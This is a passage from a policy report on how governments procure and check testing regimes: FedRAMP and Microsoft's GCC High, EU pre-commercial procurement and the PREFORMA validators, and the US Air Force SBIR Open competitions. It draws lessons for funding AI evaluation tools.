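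Cost also kept some companies out, as did the need for an agency willing to be the first sponsor. Four of the cloud companies told GAO that they had trouble finding one. A list of controls made entry easy for the scanner companies, as intended, but the cloud list was long, and a small company could spend $3 million complying with it before making its first federal sale.

GAO had already found problems with the quality of the work. Its *Cloud Computing Security*, published in December 2019, examined approvals at four agencies. At three, the assessment reports only partly met the requirement to summarise test results, and at all four the plans for fixing weaknesses were incomplete. This is again evidence about paperwork, since a well-run service can have a poor report. In the 2024 review, two companies complained that assessors interpreted the same requirements differently, and another said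 it was hard to find an assessor that matched its "priorities and budget". GAO's sample was too small to represent the market. Still, a company that can look for an assessor to suit its priorities can shop around, just as a vendor can for a Common Criteria laboratory.

### Microsoft's GCC High

The most detailed evidence on the assessors comes from a ProPublica investigation of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. ProPublica drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and began using it. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but Microsoft never produced ones with enough detail.

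Microsoft had hired two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both privately admitted they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended the service in its official report. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in writing, so it evidently knew that firms might hesitate to criticise a paying client. FedRAMP later placed Kratos under a corrective plan that could have led to the loss of its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the plan and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA denies that the system creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

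After 480 hours of review, FedRAMP ended its assessment of GCC High in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. The department would have been responsible for an unapproved system if hackers had broken into it. A new team took up the review in 2024 and managed to examine only two of the many services in the package. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies, largely because so much of the government already used it.

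Agencies were locked in to the supplier before the evaluation was finished. The rules let them use a service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, so each year of delay made it harder to refuse approval. A government department also argued its supplier's case against the government's own reviewers, which is a sign of vendor capture. The official who led that effort joined Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft says the hiring and the approval were unconnected.

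Microsoft's defence is partly persuasive. John Bergin, who represented the company, said that FedRAMP had no standard for how to draw the diagrams, and that a regulator that distrusts its accredited assessors should raise that with them. In a public reply, Microsoft described the approval as the result of "a comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". That description is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' summary, which Bergin called "pretty damning" when ProPublica read it to him.

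This shows that the government approved GCC High without knowing whether it was secure. In 2023, hackers working for the Chinese state broke into the cheaper version, GCC, which FedRAMP had also approved, and stole email from senior officials, including the commerce secretary. The breach shows that approval doesn't guarantee security, but finding out whether approval reduces the risk would require comparing breaches at approved services with breaches at similar unapproved ones. Neither GAO nor ProPublica reports such a comparison.

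### FedRAMP 20x

GSA and OMB began pressing for a faster scheme in early 2025. The result, FedRAMP 20x, moved from trial to general use with new rules in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets June 11, 2027 as the last day for new applications under the old method. Under 20x, cloud companies provide evidence taken from the running service, gathered automatically where possible, instead of long written descriptions. They also no longer need an agency sponsor.

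This helps because a written plan can be out of date by the time anyone reads it, and GAO had found that agencies still collected much of their information about approved services by hand. Other changes tie the scheme more closely to actual risk. Companies must now judge a flaw partly by whether an attacker could reach and exploit it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that they may have as little as 15 minutes to report some incidents.

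The most useful change may be that FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine the actual security measures, including program code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. An assessor in Kratos's position would find it much harder to recommend a service without seeing how it works.

But the new requirements still form a list. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains 46 short statements. Some describe a result that an assessor can test, such as whether the company disables privileged accounts in response to suspicious activity. More than half call for something to be "persistently reviewed", including staff training, security spending and support from the company's executives. Software can easily show that a review took place every month, but the quality of the review is hard to check automatically, so a company that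 wants to pass with little effort can do superficial reviews.

A checklist also misses risks that nobody anticipated when it was written. The Justice Department required that only US citizens maintain its systems, unless it granted a waiver. It learned from ProPublica's reporting in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China, whom the written security plan for GCC High did not mention. None of the 46 indicators covers where a company's engineers are, and an automated check of the encryption would not reveal this even if it were accurate.

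The reform barely changes the assessor's incentives. The cloud company still chooses and pays its assessor, and it may ask that assessor for advice during the assessment unless this is likely to compromise objectivity. FedRAMP has about two dozen staff and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Many agencies lack the staff to do that, so better evidence is of limited use to them.

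FedRAMP 20x will therefore probably produce a faster and more accurate checklist, which is worth having. It is unlikely to fix the problem that GCC High exposed, which arose mostly because the assessor depended on its client and the government depended on its supplier. No evidence yet shows whether services approved under 20x are more secure, and FedRAMP began accepting applications for the two middle classes of certification only on August 31, 2026. FedRAMP plans to revise the rules every year, so it will at least be able to correct the list sooner than NIST updated its tests for scanners.

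The outcome also matters for AI because agencies often buy AI tools as cloud services. FedRAMP approval can give an agency some evidence of how well the supplier protects its data. None of the indicators covers whether the model's answers are correct, so the agency needs a separate evaluation for that.

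## European pre-commercial procurement and the PREFORMA file-checking tools

The US programmes described so far created demand by telling agencies which products to buy. European public bodies can also use pre-commercial procurement (PCP) when no existing product meets their needs. In PCP, a group of public buyers pays several competing suppliers to design, build and test something new, and decides separately whether to buy it in quantity. Most PCP projects have produced things like hospital systems, robots and supercomputer parts. One project, PREFORMA, produced testing tools, so it is the closest precedent for a government that wants to fund the development of AI evaluation tools.

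### How a project runs

The buyers first agree on a need and describe the results they want, so that suppliers can propose different ways to achieve them. They then hold an open market consultation, in which companies and researchers tell them what is technically feasible. Bos's *Update on results from completed and ongoing FP7 and Horizon 2020 funded PCPs*, a set of European Commission slides from January 2020, reports that each consultation involved 70 to 300 companies and researchers. The call for tenders that followed usually drew 10 to 50 offers, or four to seven if the subject was specialised or the budget was low.

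The buyers sign contracts with several suppliers at once. In the first phase, each supplier writes a design. The buyers then pay the suppliers with the best designs to build prototypes, and pay those with the best prototypes to produce a few finished copies, which the buyers test under working conditions.

The last phase can include a small purchase. The European Commission's *Pre-Commercial Procurement* explains that supplies must make up less than half the value of a PCP contract, because the contract is legally for research services. Buyers who want larger quantities must run a second procurement, which is also open to companies that took no part in the first.

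This separation lets buyers see test results before they commit large sums, and keeps the first contracts small enough for young companies. Suppliers surveyed by the Commission in 2019 asked it not to merge the two steps, because most of the start-ups and small firms would otherwise not have won contracts. But passing every test does not guarantee a supplier a customer.

EU funding rules make that outcome more likely. Bos's *Legal Aspects of EU Calls Supporting PCP*, slides posted in 2026, states that the EU pays up to 100% of the eligible costs of a PCP project but at most 50% for the later purchase. A group of buyers can therefore have a product developed at almost no cost, but must pay a substantial share of the purchase if it wants to use the product widely. The group must declare an interest in deploying at least one successful product, but it does not have to promise a purchase. Adopting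 free software or giving others an incentive to adopt the product counts as deployment.

The supplier keeps the intellectual property it creates, so an AI evaluation firm could still sell its test to other customers. The buyers may use the results themselves without paying a licence fee, and they can have other firms licensed, on fair terms, to work with the results on their behalf. If the supplier fails to bring the product to market within an agreed period, or uses it against the public interest, the buyers can demand ownership of the results after hearing the supplier's reasons.

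### A budget of 5 to 7 million euros

Bos gives an example of how buyers might divide a PCP budget of 5 to 7 million euros:

| Phase | Share of budget | Number of suppliers | Payment to each supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10–15% | 4–10 | €100,000–250,000 |
| Prototype | 30–40% | 3–6 | €500,000–750,000 |
| Testing | 50–60% | 2–4 | €800,000–2.3 million |

Suppose the buyers have 6 million euros. They could pay for five designs at 150,000 euros each, three prototypes at 700,000 each and two final tests at 1.575 million each. Each finalist would receive 2.425 million in total, nearly the 2.5 million needed to build the hypothetical AI test discussed earlier and update it for two years.

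The three suppliers that drop out would receive 1.15 million in total, about a fifth of the budget. In return, the buyers could compare five designs and three working prototypes, and would finish with two rival products. If one supplier raised its price, the buyers could turn to the other.

### The Commission's survey of 11 projects

In April and May 2019, the Commission's digital department surveyed participants in 11 completed projects by email and telephone. It received answers from 94% of the 66 contractors and 98% of the 46 buyers. Of the contractors that reached phase three, 86% had put all or part of their product on the market, compared with 75% for phase two and 30% for phase one. The phase-one figure must cover only firms that went no further, because 30% of all 66 contractors would be only 20 firms, and 33 contractors reported higher revenue because of their product. Buyers in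 six of the 11 projects had deployed something their project produced.

With response rates this high, the survey can't have missed many failures, but the companies were reporting their own success to the organisation that had funded them and might fund them again. Some used the survey to ask for "More PCPs, please!" The Commission also promotes the method, and the same slides include a request for readers to help spread the word. A company could count as successful even if it had marketed only part of what it developed.

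The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these products would have appeared without PCP. The higher success rate of phase-three contractors proves little about PCP's effect, because the buyers had picked them for the quality of their work. Investors seem to have favoured the same firms. Among small and medium-sized companies, 15.6% of those starting phase one had venture capital, compared with 42.1% of those starting phase three. Some raised the money during the project, perhaps because winning a contract impressed investors, but almost half of the companies with venture capital got their first investment before the project began.

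The losing suppliers provide a rough check on the effect of the funding. SILVER, a project to develop robots for elderly care, cut its suppliers from seven to three after the design phase. Five of the seven later sold their products, so at least two did so without any project money for a prototype. Either a small design contract was enough to help them or they would have succeeded anyway.

The deployment figure is weak evidence of a lasting market, which depends on purchases made after the PCP ends. The slides list only two projects whose buyers had made such purchases by 2019, SILVER and a supercomputing project for brain research. In three others, the buyers acquired the products as part of the project. PREFORMA's buyers used free software and bought nothing. However, 2019 was early to judge, since three of the projects had ended only a year before and some large purchases were under way.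 Suppliers from one supercomputing project had already won contracts in a procurement worth 73 million euros.

Later examples show that PCP can lead to substantial sales. The EU bought 300 disinfection robots for hospitals in 2020, after Danish regions and hospitals had paid for their development. Several countries have begun buying emergency communication networks based on a PCP called BROADWAY, and the Commission expects these purchases to reach hundreds of millions of euros by 2030. The Commission chose these examples as showcases, so they are weak evidence about the typical project.

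### How the figures changed

The slides posted in 2026 repeat the 2019 results for contractors, but under a heading that mentions 349 companies and 132 buyers. Those totals cover all the projects the Commission had funded by 2020, most of which were still running at the time of the survey or were not part of it. A reader could easily assume the survey was several times larger than it was.

Another figure changed from describing buyers' aims to describing project results. According to the 2020 slides, 60% of buyers used PCP partly to obtain more open, interoperable products, meaning ones that work with other suppliers' systems. In the newer slides, 60% of projects "resulted in more interoperable solutions".

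The claim about cost is harder to trace. One of the 2020 slides attributes savings of 20% to 30% to the 11 projects. Another contains a promise of "20% better value for money", with US defence data as the source. The newer slides list a 20% cost reduction among the effects of EU-funded projects and attribute it to "removing supplier lock-in". None of the slides shows the calculation. To attribute the saving to reduced lock-in, the Commission would need to know what the buyers would have paid their old suppliers and how much of the saving came from better technology.

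The 20% figure is not good evidence of lower lock-in, but that benefit is still plausible because a buyer with two finished products to choose from is in a stronger position than a buyer with one.

### Reviews from outside

Before any of these projects finished, an independent University of Manchester study, *Review of Pre-commercial Procurement Approaches and Effects on Innovation* (Rigby, 2013), found no evaluation outside the United States that compared firms that had taken part with similar firms that had not. It also found no proper comparison of PCP with ordinary procurement, research grants or tax relief. Rigby thought this lack of evidence should make policy makers cautious about PCP.

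Rigby also describes two findings from the US small-business programme that are relevant to Europe. One researcher noted that officials had to choose projects with good commercial prospects, which are the ones most likely to go ahead without public money. Other researchers found that supported companies were more likely to create jobs if the government later bought the product. If the second finding holds in Europe, the optional second purchase may matter as much as the research contracts.

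The Commission then ordered its own study to compare PCP with traditional procurement, using experience from the United States and Europe, according to the study's summary page, *Quantifying the impact of PCP in Europe* (2014). The final report, by Bedin, Decarolis and Iossa (2015), drew its evidence from information technology. The comparison was the right one to make, but the researchers finished in September 2015, about a year before the first of the 11 projects ended, so their study can't confirm the results of the 2019 survey.

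A better test would compare companies that narrowly won a place in the next phase with those that narrowly missed one. The Commission has the scores needed, or could ask the buyers for them. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening up military innovation*, had a stronger basis for comparison in the United States, where the Air Force ran two kinds of research competition side by side.

Supporters of PCP concede that few buyers use it. The European Commission expert group report *Overcoming Legal Barriers for the Uptake of Innovation Procurement in the EU* (2025) found that the EU had repeatedly added special procedures for buying innovation and that cautious officials had avoided them. It recommended a faster, EU-wide version of PCP and changes to ordinary procurement.

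### The files that archives could not trust

An archive must keep digital files readable for decades, even after the software that made them has disappeared. Format standards help. For example, an ordinary PDF may rely on a font installed on its author's computer, and its text can display incorrectly on a computer without that font. PDF/A, the version of PDF meant for long-term storage, requires the file to contain its own fonts.

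Software often produces files that break some rules of the standard they are supposed to follow. Archives had programs called validators to catch such files, but according to CIDOC's *Preservation taken seriously* (2018), a presentation for museum documentation specialists, different validators gave different results for the same file. When a file failed, an archive could not tell whether the file or the validator was wrong.

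Nine public institutions from eight countries, led by the Swedish National Archives, set up PREFORMA to solve this problem. According to the project's record in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, they wanted reference tools for documents, images and audiovisual files. They published their call for tenders in June 2014.

veraPDF's *PREFORMA call to tender* lists what each tool had to do. It had to check a file against the format standard, and separately against the archive's own acceptance rules. It had to report any departures in a form that both people and other software could read. It also had to correct certain errors in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the content. The software had to be open source, which means that anyone may read, use and change its code.

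### What the three tools check

veraPDF checks PDF/A documents. It breaks the standard down into individual rules, tests the file against each rule and reports which ones the file fails. If a document lacks one of its fonts, for example, the archive can see which rule the file broke and ask the sender for a corrected copy.

MediaConch checks Matroska, a container that holds video and audio in one file; FFV1, which compresses video without losing detail; and LPCM, a format for uncompressed sound. DPF Manager checks TIFF, a common format for scanned pages and photographs. According to Digital Meets Culture's *About DPF Manager*, the program validates the file, modifies it if necessary to make it more suitable for preservation, and reports the results.

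These tools check files against a list of rules, so a file can pass and still be useless. A TIFF can follow every rule of the format and contain a scan too blurred to read. The separate check against the archive's own rules reduces this problem. An archive can set a minimum resolution, for example, and reject files that the standard would allow, although no format checker can detect that someone scanned the wrong page.

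Still, the PREFORMA list was closer to the real risk than the federal desktop settings were. If a file breaks the rules of its format, future software may well fail to open it or may display it wrongly. The archives also knew this problem from their own work and relied on standards developed through years of technical discussion. Buyers of AI evaluations rarely have either advantage.

### Checking the checkers

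Someone also had to test whether the new tools gave correct answers. Ferro (2016), in *Proposal for an Evaluation Framework for Compliance Checkers for Long-term Digital Preservation*, suggested treating compliance checking as classification. A checker sorts files into classes, such as those that obey a given rule and those that break it. Testers can therefore collect files whose correct classes they already know, run every checker on them and count the mistakes. Researchers have long tested search engines in a similar way.

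The count should separate good files wrongly rejected from bad files wrongly accepted, because a single accuracy score would hide the difference. Wrong rejections waste the archive's time, but a wrong acceptance may cause a loss that nobody discovers for twenty years.

The makers of veraPDF built a collection of this kind, with test files meant to cover each clause of the standard. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *veraPDF*, a directory entry last updated in July 2025, reports that Adobe and others in the industry now use the collection to test their own validators. The collection may be the most useful thing PREFORMA paid for, because it gives competing companies a common way to settle disagreements about what the standard requires and would remain useful even if archives stopped using veraPDF itself.

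AI benchmarks could benefit from something similar. OpenAI found that many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct answers, but by then the benchmark had been in use for well over a year. A buyer could ask for a set of known right and wrong answers along with the scoring program, and run the program on them before paying.

### From six suppliers to one per format

PREFORMA chose six suppliers for the design phase in November 2014, two for each type of file. In April 2015 it selected three of them to build prototypes. IASA's *PREFORMA Starts Prototyping Phase* names the winners as the veraPDF consortium for documents, the Spanish company Easy Innova for images and the French company MediaArea for video and sound. The other three were the software company Preservica and groups from two Belgian universities, KU Leuven and the Université Catholique de Louvain.

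In February 2017, Digital Meets Culture announced that all three remaining suppliers had won contracts for the testing phase. That number fits the Commission's example of two to four finalists, but these three were not competing with each other because each worked on a different format. Dividing the project by format had created three small contests, each of which ended after the design phase.

The archives therefore could not compare two working prototypes for the same format. If veraPDF had turned out badly, they would have had no second PDF supplier to switch to. But they saved money, since keeping a rival in each format would have meant paying for six prototypes instead of three. A government that wants several kinds of AI test will face the same choice. If it spreads a fixed budget over tests of cyberattack skills, biological risks and accuracy in benefit decisions, it may be able to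 afford only one supplier for each.

### The tools since 2017

Of the three tools, veraPDF has done best since the project ended in December 2017. Its makers announced in the summer of 2017 that it would become a stand-alone open-source project that September, and they have released new versions every year since. *veraPDF* (2025), a poster by Dual Lab, the company that does most of the programming, lists the additions, which include support for the fourth part of PDF/A in 2022 and for two versions of PDF/UA, a standard for documents that people with disabilities can use. Version 1.30.2, released in June 2026, included several security fixes (veraPDF, 2026).

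veraPDF also has many users. The widely used preservation systems Archivematica and Preservica both include it, although in 2015 Preservica lost the contest that produced it. The makers of LibreOffice and other free programs use veraPDF to check the PDFs their software creates. Dual Lab also sells its expertise in other forms. Its *New Release* (2026) announces an update to PDF4WCAG, an accessibility checker that draws on veraPDF.

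The directory entry lists one to five full-time staff for the veraPDF consortium and gives contributions as its main source of money. It describes the project as fairly self-sufficient, but developers work on a "best effort" basis because the project cannot afford dedicated ones. By the standard set out earlier, veraPDF is only just viable. It covers the cost of updates, but public money paid to build it, and it does not earn enough to pay for a second tool of the same size.

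MediaConch is still available and MediaArea still maintains it, though more slowly. In August 2026, AVpres (2026), a newsletter on audiovisual preservation, listed a version from May 2025 as the latest. MediaArea had updated MediaInfo in May 2026, its more popular program for reading technical details from media files. MediaConch's page on the MediaArea site asks users for donations. The formats MediaConch checks may need few changes, but a company with limited staff will naturally put its better-known product first.

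DPF Manager has the least certain future. By early 2020, the company Blueroom had licensed its further development to the Open Preservation Foundation, the British organisation that also co-founded veraPDF. An unofficial copy of the foundation's *Tools* page lists veraPDF among the programs it maintains, but not DPF Manager, which is weak evidence that the foundation has given it up. Archives can still use the program, and TRACKS's *Valideren van TIFF-bestanden met DPF-Manager*, a Belgian guide, recommends it as particularly user-friendly.

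The Saxon state library in Dresden developed a rival TIFF checker outside the project. Romeyke (2024) announced an update to it in *new release of checkit_tiff, a fast conformance checker for baseline TIFFs*. The library didn't need a PCP because it had its own files to check and staff who could write the software, but few archives have such staff.

By 2020 the Commission counted this as a success. In its slides, it reported 32,000 downloads of veraPDF and DPF Manager and 15,000 of MediaConch, by institutions in more than 150 countries, and a 60% increase in MediaArea's staff. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download every new version and another may try the program only once. Better evidence is that other companies include veraPDF in their products, because they would remove it if it caused trouble.

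PREFORMA produced lasting tools but did little to create an industry. MediaArea was already an established developer, and the veraPDF consortium consists of two non-profit bodies and a small company. That may be enough for file formats, because archives need one reliable checker more than they need several to choose from.

### Open source as a remedy for lock-in

Under ordinary PCP terms, buyers can use the results and have another firm licensed to work on them, which already gives some protection against supplier lock-in. But that firm has to get and understand the original supplier's code, which is much easier when the code is open source. CIDOC reports that all three PREFORMA suppliers published their tools under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone change the program and pass on the changed version under the same terms. If MediaArea stopped work on MediaConch, an archive could hire any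 competent programmer to fix it without asking permission.

The three tools also run on the archive's own computers and check files in public formats. An archive can replace veraPDF with another PDF/A validator and keep all its files. With an open-source AI test, an agency could likewise keep the questions and the scoring program after changing supplier, so its new results would stay comparable with its old ones.

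But the right to maintain a program doesn't ensure that anyone will, and DPF Manager appears to have been neglected. Every archive that uses TIFF would benefit from an updated checker, but each would rather another archive paid for it. PREFORMA's nine buyers had no contract that covered maintenance after 2017. A small yearly payment from each could have helped. A government that buys open-source AI tests should probably set aside money for updates from the start.

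Open source also removes the easiest way to earn money from a tool, because a firm can't charge fifteen customers 100,000 euros each for a program they can download free. The firm has to rely on donations, support contracts or related products, as Dual Lab does with PDF4WCAG. These bring in a modest income compared with what a firm could hope to earn from a successful private benchmark, so fewer firms would bid for contracts that require open source.

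Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI tests than for file checkers, because AI test questions lose much of their value once developers can train models on them. Publishing a PDF validator's code doesn't undermine its checks, and may help authors produce more correct files. A government could require open software for running and scoring AI tests while keeping the questions secret. It would own the questions itself, or give them to a second organisation for safekeeping, so that no single firm could use control of them to pressure the government.

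### The industry behind the rules

The archives run the checkers themselves, and the people who send them files neither choose the tool nor pay for the result. PREFORMA did better in this respect than the American laboratories and cloud assessors. Anyone who doubts a result can read the code or run another validator.

Industry helped shape the rules. The PDF Association, which leads the veraPDF consortium with the Open Preservation Foundation, represents PDF software companies, whose products create many of the files that veraPDF checks. Johnson and Doubrov, who worked on the tool, argue that this partnership between industry and heritage institutions gave veraPDF an active community. It also gave the tool's results authority, since companies are less likely to dispute a validator they helped to build.

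Programmers who have to turn a standard into tests soon find out which passages are unclear. Dual Lab worked with the committee responsible for the PDF/A standard to settle ambiguous passages. MediaArea worked even more closely with the international group that was still writing the standards for Matroska and FFV1. Its *MediaConch newsletter no 10* (2017) describes how it developed the checker alongside that group and improved the program partly to support the group's work.

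The same closeness would let a supplier write rules that suit its own product, a form of vendor capture. There is no sign that this happened, and the suppliers had little to gain from it. MediaArea, for example, would earn nothing from making a video format's rules easier to pass. AI companies have a far stronger interest in easy tests, because a bad result could lose them a contract or delay a product. A public buyer could still use their technical help to find ambiguous questions, as long as someone else set the final wording and the pass mark.

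### Three years to a first version

PREFORMA took three years from its call for tenders in June 2014 to version 1.0 of veraPDF in June 2017. That was acceptable because PDF/A changes slowly and the tool is still in use nine years later. A test of the most capable AI models may be useful for only about two years. If a government had ordered SWE-bench Verified through PCP on the same timetable, the test would probably have been too easy for the latest models by the time it was delivered.

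The Commission allows a "fast-track" version that combines prototyping and testing in one phase, but this removes one round of selection and some of the competition that justifies the method. PCP would better suit products that change more slowly, such as software for running tests, methods for checking scoring programs, and tests of whether a benefits system meets a fixed minimum standard.

No European buyer appears to be planning a pre-commercial procurement (PCP) of AI evaluation tools yet. The EU's calls to support PCP and related purchases total 203.8 million euros for 2026 and 110.6 million for 2027, mostly for energy, health, security, cities and research facilities. None mentions AI evaluation, although one 2027 call, worth 10 million, is open to any topic. The European AI Office has instead used ordinary service contracts for its own model evaluations.

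## The US Air Force small-business research programme

The European Commission could not show what its PCP suppliers would have achieved without public money. Researchers could show this for a similar programme in the US Air Force because they obtained the scores of both winning and losing firms. They also compared competitions in which the Air Force described the product it wanted with competitions in which firms could propose anything they thought it could use. A government that wants AI evaluation tools also has to choose between describing the tools it wants and letting firms propose their own.

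### The phases of SBIR

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) in 1982. Federal agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must reserve 3.2% of that money for SBIR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Eleven agencies take part, and in the 2022 financial year they committed $4.4 billion. The University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026) puts the total since 1982 at more than $81 billion for over 34,000 firms. That total includes a smaller sister programme for joint projects with research institutions.

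A Phase I award pays a firm to find out whether its idea is feasible, and a Phase II award pays for a prototype. In Phase III the firm sells the result to private customers or to an agency, which must pay from a budget other than the programme's. The agency can award the Phase III contract without a new competition.

An SBIR award may therefore lead to a much larger sale. The military must sign a non-SBIR contract with the firm before it can use the technology, as Howell and colleagues point out, so a prototype without one does little for the military. They cite the economists Belenzon and Cioaca, who showed that government research contracts lead firms to invest more of their own money because a sale without competition may follow. European PCP, by contrast, opens the later purchase to every company. The American arrangement gives firms a stronger reason to invest but protects the buyer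 less against supplier lock-in.

### Open and Conventional competitions

By the 2010s, policymakers worried that the Defense Department's SBIR money kept going to the same firms and produced little that the military used. Only 20% to 25% of the department's Phase I money went to firms that had won nothing from the department in the previous three years.

The Air Force had always run what the researchers call Conventional competitions, each for a narrowly specified product, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft or a "Cyber Attack model using game theory". In May 2018 it added Open competitions, which did not specify a technology. In the announcement, the Air Force said it was looking for "unknown unknowns". A winning firm had to find a part of the Air Force that might buy its product and write a report on whether the product could meet that customer's needs.

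Open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months for Conventional awards. In the study's main sample, roughly half of the applications to Open competitions succeeded, against one in six for Conventional ones. Otherwise the two kinds of competition ran at the same time under the same rules, and sometimes the same officials scored applications to both.

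### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Firms that win awards usually do better afterwards than firms that lose, but they may have been better firms to begin with. To address this problem, Howell and colleagues compared applicants just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it. Officials independently scored each application on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the Air Force funded the applications with the highest total scores until the money ran out.

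Suppose a competition has money for ten awards. The firms in tenth and eleventh place may be one point apart, and a slightly stricter official could have reversed their order, but only the tenth gets a contract. If, across hundreds of competitions, firms just above the cutoff later do much better than firms just below it, the award is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design, where the discontinuity is a sudden jump in later success at the cutoff.

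The method would fail if officials could raise a favoured firm's score above the cutoff for winning. The researchers found no unusual cluster of firms just above the cutoff, and firms on either side were similar in age, size and past contracts. One official would also have found it hard to fix a result, because the officials scored separately and their scores differed considerably. In 81% of applications, at least one score was on the opposite side of the cutoff from the final result, as when a losing firm scored higher for technology than the lowest winner.

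The calculation estimates the effects of both kinds of award together:

change in a winner's chance of success = a + (b × Open)

Here "Open" is 1 for an Open competition and 0 for a Conventional one, so a is the effect of a Conventional award and a + b is the effect of an Open award. The full model compares firms only with others in the same competition, adjusts for their scores and ranks, and gives more weight to firms near the award cutoff. For the chance of a later defence contract, a was −8.6 percentage points and b was 20.0, so an Open award raised that chance by 11.4 points.

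The researchers had 21,365 proposals that 6,701 firms submitted between 2003 and 2019, but the Air Force had accidentally destroyed the scores for several of those years. Their main sample is the 2,283 firms that applied for the first time between 2017 and 2019. They followed these firms until January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award.

### The effects of winning

The table gives the main results, with effects in percentage points.

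| Later outcome | Share of all applicants | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-SBIR defence contract over $50,000 | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 |

Open awards helped firms win ordinary military contracts, raise money from investors and patent inventions. Conventional awards had none of these effects, but they made firms more likely to win further SBIR awards. The statistical evidence for this programme lock-in is fairly weak in the main sample. It is stronger in the data for 2003 to 2016, before Open competitions existed, when a Conventional award raised the chance of repeated SBIR awards by 5.7 percentage points.

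In a March 2023 version of the study, Howell and colleagues found that 24.5% of Open applicants eventually won a defence contract and that an Open award raised the chance by 11.6 points, rather than 11.4. About half the applicants received awards. If the effect was the same for all of them, the rate was 24.5 − (0.5 × 11.6), or about 19%, without an award and about 30% with one. Of every 100 award winners, then, about 19 would have got a contract anyway, 11 or 12 got one because of the award, and about 70 got none.

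These small awards brought a good return. A hundred of them cost $5 million, or about $430,000 for each additional firm that went on to supply the military. The full cost is higher because many winners also received Phase II awards, which average about $830,000.

The size of the effect is uncertain, as the probability value reported for the 11.4-point estimate implies a range of roughly 2 to 21 points. The evidence that Open awards work is still better than the evidence on how far they outperform Conventional ones. The 2023 version, which included firms that had won SBIR awards before and counted contracts signed within two years in its main results, found that an Open award raised the chance of a contract by 9.8 points and a Conventional award by 2.9. That difference could have been due to chance. Much of the 20-point gap in the later version comes from the estimated 8.6-point fall for Conventional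 awards, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Did Open competitions attract different firms?

Open applicants were more likely to be in Silicon Valley, Boston or New York, and 9.7% of them already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% of Conventional applicants. Perhaps any award would have helped such firms. If so, the Air Force could have kept its detailed specifications and simply advertised in different places.

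Adjusting for each firm's age, size and field of technology barely changed the results. Open's advantage in winning defence contracts was larger among older firms than younger ones, so start-ups do not explain it. Its advantage in raising venture capital came almost entirely from younger firms.

Another test used only Conventional competitions, some of which left firms more freedom than others. The researchers used software to compare the texts of the applications to each competition, since widely differing applications probably meant a loose topic. Winning in one of the tighter competitions made a firm 3.4 percentage points less likely to patent anything later, whereas winning in the loosest third made it about 4 points more likely. The tighter and looser competitions had very similar applicants. Loose topics also seemed to help firms win defence contracts, but that result was no longer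 statistically significant after adjusting for firm age, size and technology.

The most convincing test covers 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before 2018 and later applied to an Open one. These were established companies, and more than half had already held defence contracts. Winning an Open award still raised their chance of a further contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was smaller and could have been due to chance.

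Firms may also have differed in ways the data do not record. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about such differences, Open's advantage for defence contracts fell by about half. The 2023 version also compared Open with two other military reforms, which kept specific topics but attracted start-ups through faster contracts and visits to technology hubs. Open awards had larger effects than awards under either reform.

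Together, the tests are good evidence that letting a firm propose a product helps it reach military customers, regardless of which firms apply. The venture capital result depends much more on attracting the kind of firm that investors like.

### Limits of the study

The estimates are most reliable for firms near the award line, but Conventional firms that narrowly won had beaten most of their rivals, while Open firms that narrowly won were about average. The researchers found no sign that the best-scoring winners gained more than other winners, or that the number of winners affected the results. This makes the problem less serious, but they could not observe what would have happened to a top-ranked firm without an award.

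Three years is also a short time in military purchasing. A longer follow-up might show better results for Conventional firms, whose products often needed more development, although the awards from 2003 to 2016 had plenty of time to lead to contracts and showed no benefit. It might also show programme lock-in among Open firms. Nearly all the firms that applied to Open competitions in 2020 had won no Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, but Open competitions were then only two years old, so few firms could have become repeat winners.

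A contract is an imperfect measure of success. The researchers could link a contract to a firm but usually not to a particular technology, so some contracts may have been for unrelated work. A contract also doesn't show that the product performed well. The military will probably find out whether a radio or drone works by using it, but a poor AI test can stay in use for years because it still produces plausible scores.

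The researchers were also close to the programme. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell served as an unpaid Defense Department employee to do the research. That access gave them the losing firms' scores, which the Air Force never publishes, and the award line left them little room to choose a comparison group that favoured the programme. Still, an independent team should repeat the analysis at another agency. By 2021 seven of the 11 agencies with SBIR programmes used open competitions, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to hold at least one a year. But GAO has warned that faults in the government's SBIR data may make it hard to compare the results of open competitions with those of other SBIR competitions.

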